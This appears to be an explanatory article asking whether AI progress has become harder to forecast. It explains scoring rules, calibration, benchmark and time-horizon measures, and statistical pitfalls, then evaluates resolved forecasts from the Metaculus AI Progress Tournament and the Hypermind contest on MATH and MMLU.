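# Is AI progress becoming harder to forecast? Evidence from prediction tournaments

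## How AI progress is forecast and scored

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, or what effects they will have, by a certain date. A forecaster gives a probability or a number and later compares it with what happened. People have made scored forecasts of this kind since about 2019, and enough of them have come due to test the common suspicion that AI progress gets harder to predict as it speeds up.

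There is dispute even over whether AI progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one piece of evidence that it is. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and it had unusual access to Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

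Later the same month Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that popular extrapolations badly overstate what AI does in practice. Naam found that the length of task one extrapolation predicted AI could manage was 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from inside Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These findings can all be true, since AI's test scores may climb quickly while its performance on ordinary office work lags behind.

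Accurate forecasts matter because rules take years to write. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal (April 2021) to entry into force (August 2024). Forecasters have often been surprised, sometimes within weeks, as a METR researcher admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

The forecasts that get the most attention concern artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, and they don't help test accuracy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that estimated dates had moved earlier across expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, within a year. This shift doesn't show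 whether the experts were right, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The usable evidence on accuracy comes from shorter-term questions about more mundane developments.

### From wording to resolution

A forecasting question is a question about the future with rules, fixed in advance, for settling the answer. Forecasters call that settling "resolution".

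Suppose a university group publishes LedgerTest, a set of 500 bookkeeping tasks with known answers, and the best AI system solves 41% of them. Someone then proposes the question "Will AI be good at bookkeeping by 2028?" This fails a test that Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant looking at the future could say definitely whether the event happened. The clairvoyant couldn't say, because the question doesn't define "good".

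A better version is "Will any AI system score at least 80% on LedgerTest before 1 January 2028, according to the official LedgerTest leaderboard?" This version has a threshold, a date and a source. The fine print covers whether a system with web access counts, whether a score counts if only the developer has reported it, and what happens if the leaderboard goes offline. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, wants question authors to think of such cases beforehand and name a fallback source. It normally rejects a question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

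The question opens on 1 January 2027. Forecasters enter probabilities and can revise them until the question closes. On 9 October 2027 the leaderboard shows a system at 83%, and the question resolves Yes, almost three months early. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. For a few especially important questions, the site names a Resolution Council, an individual or group authorized to judge the outcome.

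If the university group had found mistakes in 60 of the tasks and replaced the whole test, the 83% would have belonged to a version the question didn't cover. Administrators could then have annulled the question, even though everyone knew what had happened. If instead the leaderboard had vanished and press reports had conflicted, the facts themselves would have been unclear and the question would have resolved as "Ambiguous". Forecasters receive no score in either case.

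### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, where people forecast many questions and organisers later score the forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) recruited 39 superforecasters who had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and it is unclear whether that skill carries over to AI. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of AI, and many of these experts have never had a forecast scored.

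Anyone can join an open crowd. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi are also open, but traders stake money on shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar share can be read as a probability of about 70%. Single authors also publish predictions and later review them. Their records are easy to follow but contain few questions, and the author usually chose the questions and sometimes scores the predictions too.

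Four organisations collect most of the forecasts that matter here:

- Metaculus lets anyone forecast without staking money, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists accuracy rankings, medals and cash prizes among the incentives.
- Hypermind is a French company that runs prediction markets and prize contests, often for outside sponsors.
- The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock and several of the *ForecastBench* researchers work, puts the same questions to superforecasters, experts and the public.
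- AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends to general readers, runs yearly surveys on what AI will achieve in the coming year.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster had given the LedgerTest question 70%. The usual mark for such a forecast is the Brier score:

(f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The event happened, so the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If every system had fallen short, it would have scored 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

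Why square the gap? Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through a simpler rule, under which the score is just the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Ask whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast is about 17%, and it earns 0.72 points on average. A forecast of 5% earns 0.80. The simple rule therefore pays people to exaggerate. The Brier score does not. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f, the expected score is

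p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when f equals p. Statisticians call a rule "proper" when honesty is the best policy in this sense. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects 0.21. The same forecaster expects 0.25 from saying 90%, which is no better than saying 50%.

Forecasting skill cannot reduce the last term, p(1 − p). Even a perfect forecaster will, on average, get worse Brier scores on questions that are close to coin flips than on near-certainties.

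The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also proper, but higher is better, and a perfect score is 0. The two rules differ most over confident mistakes:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
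| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the penalty under a log score has no limit, so a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens loses an infinite number of points. Metaculus prevents this by limiting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Metaculus converts log scores into two numbers that are easier to interpret. The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Peer scores work for ranking forecasters, but they cannot show whether AI has become harder to forecast. They add up to zero on every question, so the crowd's average Peer score would stay at zero even if the whole crowd got worse every year.

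Scores also depend on when forecasts are made. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the planned life of a question, so an early forecast and a late revision both count. Other scorers use only the forecast that stood on one chosen day. Both methods are defensible, but forecasting a week ahead is usually easier than forecasting a year ahead, so comparing scores between years means little if the lead times differ.

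### Calibration, groups and ranges

One forecast provides almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill. If an event given a 70% probability doesn't happen, the forecaster may have judged badly or been unlucky. Calibration is measured across many questions, by checking whether about 70% of the events that someone put at 70% happened. Distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 60% takes roughly 80 questions, all given 70% and all independent of each other. AI questions are often not independent, since one strong new model can settle several on the same day.

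Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. If half of all questions resolve Yes, a person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will. The Brier and log scores reward both calibration and moving away from 50% in the right direction.

The standard summary of a group's forecasts is the median, the middle forecast when they are sorted from lowest to highest. If five people forecast 2%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 75%, the median is 60%. The 2% forecast pulls the mean down to 52% but has little effect on the median. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and hides it when a question first opens so that early forecasts don't influence later ones. The median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters because their errors partly cancel. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if nearly everyone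 underestimates AI, the median will be too low however large the group is.

Many AI questions need a number instead of a yes or no, such as "What will the top LedgerTest score be on 31 December 2027?" The forecaster answers with a probability distribution, for example one with a quarter of the probability below 62%, half below 70% and a quarter above 79%. The log score depends on how much probability the forecaster placed near the true value, so a narrow distribution scores very well if it is in the right place and very badly if it isn't. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about half of all outcomes should fall within the middle half of the distribution, which is 62% to 79% in this example.

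Some surveys collect only a single best guess from each forecaster. Analysts can measure how far off the guess was and in which direction, but not whether the forecaster was overconfident or underconfident.

### What the forecasts are about

Most scored AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI estimates that this usually takes one to three years. Its data include GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023. GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems, but GPT-5 had reached 91% by August 2025.

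Saturation makes long-run trends hard to see, so Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The joining works because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests. A statistical model looks for the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark that together best fit all the known scores:

score = σ(α[C − D])

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α reflects how widely the problems vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 130 should score about 12% and a model at 150 about 88%. Models at 170 and 180 should both score above 99%, so distinguishing them requires a harder benchmark. One version of the index used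 1,123 evaluations of 147 models across 39 benchmarks. It put GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150, but the units have no everyday meaning, so these numbers don't describe what either model can do.

METR's time horizon is easier to picture but covers a narrower field, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. An AI system then tries each task, normally six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the AI's chance of success falls as the time humans need rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

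An AI with a two-hour horizon is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so the two hours are not the time it spends working. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

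Equal multiples on this scale may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The scale also has too few long tasks at the top end. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

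A "reasoning model" is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In Epoch AI's results for OTIS Mock AIME, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 6%. Five weeks later, o1-preview scored 31% and o1-mini, at its high setting, scored 47%. Anyone who fitted a trend line that summer had no such jump in their data.

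## Choosing a measure that separates unpredictability from speed

A forecaster who missed the 2024 jump on OTIS Mock AIME made a large error, but a large error in a year of fast progress doesn't establish that AI has become harder to predict. People who say that it has may mean any of these things:

- AI is progressing faster than it used to.
- Forecasts are biased low, so most results come in above them.
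- Forecasts are more scattered around the results, or forecasters are more confident than their record justifies.
- Forecasters have lost skill, meaning that they beat a simple baseline such as "the trend continues" by less than before.

Only greater scatter, overconfidence and lost skill clearly mean that forecasting has become harder. Fast progress along a known curve is easy to predict, and a forecaster who is always 10 points too low can correct the error by adding 10 points.

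### Speed, bias and noise

The evidence for faster progress is fairly good. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit these three measures best, and the reasoning trend rose roughly two to three times as fast. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The study also did not test forecasters, and progress could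 have been as predictable as before once the new slope was visible.

Bias and noise are both errors, and the usual summary adds them together:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

Suppose Ruth and Owen each forecast four benchmark scores. Ruth's forecasts are too low by 8, 10, 10 and 12 points. Owen's are 11 too low, 12 too high, 9 too low and 8 too high. Their mean squared errors are almost the same, 102 for Ruth and 102.5 for Owen. But adding 10 points to each of Ruth's forecasts would reduce her mean squared error to 2, while no fixed adjustment would reduce Owen's.

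*Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of stock analysts' earnings estimates, also distinguishes systematic bias from other sources of inaccuracy. Bias is easy to observe and correct, unlike the others, so it was surprising that so many analysts had a large bias. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing bias before combining several people's forecasts.

The correction works only while the bias is stable. If Ruth adds her 10 points and AI then scores 20 points above what her old method predicted, she is still 10 points low. A bias that changes unpredictably from year to year is in practice noise. Nearly any bias looks correctable in hindsight, so the fair way to test a correction is to estimate it on earlier years and apply it to later ones.

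A Brier score combines the effects of bias, noise and information, which is roughly how well forecasts track what happens. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared language models trained to forecast under different scoring rules and divided each model's improvement among these three components. A model trained on the Brier score improved mostly in information. Another rule mainly reduced bias, and under two others extra noise cancelled part of the gain. The division is an estimate because it depends on an assumed statistical model, but it shows why a worse average Brier score for AI questions wouldn't reveal which component was responsible.

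Forecasters can also be badly overconfident without being biased in either direction. Dillon looked at 16 numeric questions in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*. Eight results implied faster or less safe progress than the forecast, and eight implied the opposite. But only two of the 16 fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, compared with the eight or so expected from a well-calibrated crowd. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would get so few by chance about once in 500 times. Some surprises had little to do with AI research. In one case, bitcoin mining had driven up the price of graphics chips.

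### Skill over a baseline

A skill score compares a forecaster's error with the error of a mechanical rule:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

If a forecaster has an error of 15 and the mechanical baseline has an error of 20, the forecaster's skill is 25%. A skill of zero means the forecaster only matched the baseline, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse.

Economists have faced the same question about inflation. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) concluded that it had become "both harder and easier to forecast". Their baseline predicted inflation from its own past. For forecasts a year ahead, its typical error fell from 1.89 percentage points in 1970–1983 to 0.62 in 1984–2004, because inflation had become much calmer. A second model also used unemployment, and its mean squared error went from 12% below the baseline's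 in the earlier period to 48% above it in the later one. Raw errors alone would have suggested that this model was improving, because its typical error fell from about 1.8 points to 0.75.

With AI, raw errors are probably misleading in the opposite direction. If progress speeds up, forecasters' errors may grow while their skill relative to a trend line stays the same, because the trend line's errors grow just as much.

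The choice of baseline can determine whether forecasting appears to have become harder. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?*, a reply to Stock and Watson, replaced their baseline with one that links inflation to its future values as well as its past ones, and found little change in forecast accuracy. In AI, a "no change" baseline can make forecasters look more skilled simply because progress is faster. Suppose a forecaster is always 10 points off. In a year when a benchmark score rises by 20 points, the forecaster's skill over "no change" is 50%. In a year when the score rises by 40, it is 75%, although the forecaster is no more accurate. Against a trend line that is also 10 points off each year, the skill is zero in both years.

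### Errors in level and errors in date

Some measures of AI, including METR's time horizon, grow roughly exponentially. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt estimated that the horizon's doubling time had been about 210 days historically, then 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Doubling times of seven and four months are therefore reasonable examples of slow and fast growth.

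If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. Over a year that is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in the slow case and 2^(12/4), or 8, in the fast one. The table follows a time horizon that starts at two hours:

| | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Horizon after a year | 6.6 hours | 16 hours |
| Date error if the forecast is half the true level | 7 months | 4 months |
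| Level error if the forecast is 3 months behind | 1.7 hours (26% too low) | 6.5 hours (41% too low) |

A forecast that is wrong by one doubling is wrong by a factor of two in either case. On the calendar, however, it is seven months out when growth is slow and only four when growth is fast. In general:

date error = T × log₂(true level ÷ forecast level)

So faster progress can make errors in level larger while making errors in date smaller. Forecasters who were seven months behind in the slow period and five months behind in the fast one would go from predicting 50% of the true level to predicting 42%. They would have become more accurate about when AI will reach a given level, but less accurate about how capable it will be on a given day. The error in date matters to a company that needs to know when AI will reach a particular threshold, while someone planning for the end of next year needs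 to know the error in level.

Getting the speed wrong is worse, because the error compounds. A forecaster who assumes a seven-month doubling time when the true figure is four months will underestimate progress by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 5.9 after two.

Measurement problems affect levels more than growth rates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about eight months of progress if the pace is slow and five if it is fast. The analysis couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people on harder tasks, which might also change the doubling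 time.

METR has also moved to a version of its measure with more tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had affected its results. A forecast made on the old version may therefore differ from a result on the new one just because the measure changed. Fithian also found that doublings don't all represent the same amount of progress.

### Why percentage scores mislead

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle, and slowly again near 100%, so the size of a forecasting error depends heavily on where the score is on the curve.

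Take LedgerTest, the invented bookkeeping benchmark, and suppose that its top score follows such a curve, climbing about five points a month when it is near 50%. More precisely, the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, rise by 0.2 each month. A forecaster who is always exactly three months behind gets these results:

| True score | Forecast | Error |
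|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 80% | 69% | 11 points |
| 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| 99% | 98% | 1 point |

The forecaster's error in points falls by more than 90% as the benchmark saturates, even though their timing doesn't improve. When question writers switch to a harder benchmark, with scores near the middle of the range, errors jump again. An analyst comparing the two years would see a sudden drop in accuracy caused entirely by the change of benchmark.

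One remedy is to measure errors in log-odds or convert them into months. This works well in the middle of the curve but poorly at the top, where a single point corresponds to three months and a few mistakes in the answer key can shift the result by more than that. It also requires an assumption about the curve's shape. METR avoids fitting an S-shaped curve to the growth of time horizons partly because, with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences can lead to very different ceilings.

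### The share of gain foreseen

A simple way to adjust for speed is to ask how much of the improvement a forecaster expected:

share of gain foreseen = (forecast − starting score) ÷ (actual score − starting score)

Suppose the top LedgerTest score is 41% when someone forecasts 62% for the end of the year, and the score then reaches 83%. The forecaster expected a gain of 21 points and the actual gain was 42, so the share of gain foreseen is 50%. An exact forecast gives 100%, and an overestimate gives more. In a slower year, with an expected gain of 10 points and an actual gain of 20, the share would also be 50%, although the error would be 10 points instead of 21.

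If the share is close to 50% every year, forecasters have a stable bias and could correct it by doubling the gain they expect. If it goes from 50% to 140% to 20%, no single multiplier would correct the forecasts. The variation from year to year is therefore at least as informative as the average.

The measure fails badly when scores barely change. If LedgerTest rises from 41% to 43% and the forecast was 46%, the share is 250%, even though the forecast was only three points too high. Averaging that with the 50% above gives 150%, which looks like serious overestimation. Adding up the gains before calculating the share is safer. Across the two cases, forecasters expected a total gain of 26 points and the actual gain was 44, so the share is 59%.

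Ceilings cause a different distortion. Suppose a score goes from 90% to 98% when the forecast was 94%. The share is 50% in points but only 33% in log-odds, which give more weight to the last few points because they are harder to gain. The ceiling also makes overestimates hard to see, since even a forecast of 100% would give a share of just 125% in points. The choice of scale matters just as much for quantities that grow exponentially. If a time horizon rises from 2 hours to 16 and the forecast was 6.6, the share is 33% in hours and 57% in doublings. Analysts should choose the scale before they see the results.

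People can also disagree about the starting score. If a developer had already reported 50% on LedgerTest but the official leaderboard still listed 41%, the same forecast of 62% would have predicted 36% of the gain measured from the developer's figure and 50% of the gain measured from the official one.

### What a fair comparison over time needs

To test whether AI has become harder to forecast, an analyst should compare forecasts made equally far ahead by similar people on similar questions, and score them against the same baseline. Forecasting records rarely meet all these conditions.

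Dillon used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's duration. This sensibly avoids counting last-minute forecasts, but the time between forecast and outcome still varies with the length of the question. It is about 58 days for a 77-day question, the median length among the yes-or-no questions Dillon scored, and 18 months for a two-year question.

The mix of questions is harder to hold constant, because faster progress can make a question easier or harder. When time horizons grow 8-fold in a year, it is easy to predict that they will at least double, but the odds that they will reach eight times their starting level are about even.

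Statistical adjustments don't fully solve this. To account for people choosing easy questions, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracted the average Brier score on each question from each person's score and divided by the spread. This makes it possible to rank people who answered different questions, but it also removes any increase in difficulty that affected everyone, which a comparison between years is supposed to find.

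Questions about dates have their own selection problem, because those that have already resolved are disproportionately the ones where something happened early. Dillon found 41 questions of the form "when will this happen?" Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected, which alone would suggest that forecasters had badly underestimated AI. Across all 41, including the unresolved ones, the crowd had given 11 at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis. Its probabilities implied that about six or more of those 11 would have resolved, but only four had. The full set therefore hints that the crowd expected events slightly too soon, though Dillon gave this little weight, partly because one more question perhaps ought to have resolved.

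Participation also changes. The typical question in Metaculus' specialist AI section had 12 predictions at the point where Dillon took the forecast, compared with 39 for the other AI questions. A median of 12 forecasts is noisier than a median of 39, so a change in participation can look like a change in predictability.

### How many questions are enough

The number of questions needed depends on how much scores vary and how small a change the analyst wants to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing language models on tests, and it can be adapted to the average Brier scores of two periods with different questions:

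n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of questions in each period, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores, and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic, since a well-calibrated forecaster who always says 70% has one of 0.18, and one who always says 90% has one of 0.24. To detect a change of 0.05:

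n = 7.85 × (0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 251

Each period therefore needs about 250 independent questions. Metaculus's analysis of its own AI record included only 64 yes-or-no questions, with an average Brier score of 0.207, and 88 numeric ones. Splitting the 64 into two equal periods would leave 32 in each, enough to detect only a change of 0.14 or more. The average score would have to rise from 0.207 to about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.33 that Metaculus calculates for random guesses. If it rose to 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, the test would detect the change only about one time in seven.

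Comparing forecasters with a baseline on the same questions can help, because hard questions tend to worsen both scores. Karger and colleagues explain that their tests can distinguish two models with wide individual margins of error because the models' accuracy is closely correlated across questions. If forecasters' scores and the baseline's had a correlation of 0.9, about 50 questions per period would be enough to detect a change of 0.05 in the gap between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the comparison would not reduce the number of questions needed.

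Even so, fairly large differences in ability are hard to detect. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated tournaments between a forecaster who always knew the true probability and rivals with various amounts of random error. A rival whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still won about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. But the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 raised scores on many mathematics and coding benchmarks within months, so a forecaster who missed that one development was wrong on many questions at once. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence may make their results look too certain, but they are partly reassured by the wide range of subjects their questions cover, which a tournament devoted to AI lacks.

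Miller measured this effect on three language-model tests that contain groups of related questions. Accounting for the groups multiplied the margin of error by 1.1 on one test, 1.9 on another and 3 on the third. Offsetting a threefold increase would take nine times as many questions, or about 2,250 instead of 250.

For a year of AI questions that are all equally correlated, the effective number of independent questions is:

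effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between the scores on any two questions. If r is 0.2, then 50 questions are worth fewer than five independent ones, and 500 are still worth only about five. Beyond a few dozen questions, almost all the additional information has to come from additional years.

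## Scoring the tournament forecasts made from 2019 to 2022

The oldest sizeable records come from three contests: a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, a Hypermind contest that opened in 2021, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. All three started before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their questions, forecasters and lead times differ too much for their average scores to show a trend. But both later contests asked about two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, so we can compare several groups' forecasts for the same tests as scores rose.

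### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. For its tournament, Metaculus asked 111 questions with lead times from six months to more than six years, and there was prize money for accurate forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the crowd's final forecasts on them, with a warning that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. The questions fell into four groups:

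- the best scores on AI benchmarks
- computing hardware, such as how much calculation a dollar buys on the best graphics chip, or the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers
- the number of new papers in particular subfields of machine learning
- economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies.

To test for bias, Prieto checked where each result landed in the crowd's probability distribution. A result at the 80th percentile means that the crowd had placed 80% of its probability on lower values. For a well-calibrated crowd, results spread evenly over the percentiles. If they pile up at the top, the crowd has been guessing too low. (For measures where a lower number meant faster progress, Prieto reversed the scale.)

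The spread of all 69 results did not differ significantly from an even one on a standard statistical test, so the crowd looked unbiased. When Prieto separated the groups, however, the results showed that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing hardware and the number of papers. These errors had cancelled out in the combined results. Forecasters had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain this. The difference between benchmarks and the other groups was statistically significant, though this was less certain for economics.

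Prieto had reservations about concluding that AI improves faster than people expect on tests and slower than they expect in the real world. Some of the overestimates had little to do with AI progress. Most of the top 500 supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some of the best had no graphics chips. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference dates than on how fast the field is growing. There were also only about 17 resolved questions per group on average, so the underestimates of benchmark progress could have been due to chance, although forecasters in both later contests underestimated benchmarks again.

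The crowd's average log score was 0.70, where spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. This was lower than the 2.17 that Metaculus averaged on numeric questions about all topics. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread, which is better than it sounds because even a perfect forecaster often loses to an even spread. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice gives more than an even share of probability only to totals from 5 to 9, which come up two-thirds of the time. Many of the tournament's questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for Metaculus and made them harder.

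The size of the misses is more troubling. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too high. Prieto found no common cause behind the biggest surprises, and none seemed to involve a new paper that broke the record just before the deadline.

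Prieto also found no sign that forecasts with longer lead times were worse, but this is weak evidence that lead time doesn't matter. The estimated effect of lead time on the log score was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit was days, as seems likely, the score could still fall by 0.7 with each extra year, which would eliminate the crowd's whole advantage over an even spread. Forecasts were also no better on questions with more forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100, and beyond about 25 an extra person probably adds very little.

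The nearest thing to evidence of a decline over time is a comparison with Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020. The average log score on numeric questions was 1.77 in that earlier set, compared with 0.70 in the tournament. However, the earlier average covers only 11 questions, and the people who answered them were a different group, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. They showed no bias in either direction, and on 23 yes-or-no questions they were, if anything, slightly underconfident.

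### MATH, MMLU and the Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, published forecasts that his research group had commissioned from Hypermind. His blog post *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Bounded Regret, 2021) introduced six questions, two about the geopolitics of AI and four about its capabilities. For each capability question, forecasters predicted the best score on a benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

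MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Its creators tested it on computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%, while the best AI system scored about 7%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to professional level. Random guessing would score about 25%. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can still classify images after someone has altered them to fool it.

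The forecasts for June 2022 turned out like this:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, which should contain the true result nine times in ten. According to the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They overestimated progress only on the robustness benchmark, which is closer to a measure of safety than of raw ability.

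The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 points, which was 13% of the actual gain of 43.4 points. In log-odds, which allow for the slow start of an S-shaped curve, they predicted 26% of the gain. For MMLU, the share depends on the starting score. Forecasters predicted 56% of the gain measured from GPT-3's score of 44% when the benchmark came out in 2020, but 41% measured from the record of 49.8% at the time of the contest. I trust the lower figure more because forecasters could see the newer record.

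The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a language model that Google trained further on mathematical text and published on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of the largest underestimate in the contest, so one release date can greatly affect a yearly score. The timing doesn't excuse the forecasters, because someone who thinks a score above 20% is extremely unlikely in June shouldn't see 50% in July either.

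The forecasters' errors may partly reflect a weak incentive to try hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person for each yearly question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he had been free to enter any distribution. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

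Steinhardt had a better way to check whether low pay and software limits explained the underestimate. He had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the width of the distribution. They also underestimated progress, since Minerva's score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk at the end of that year, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

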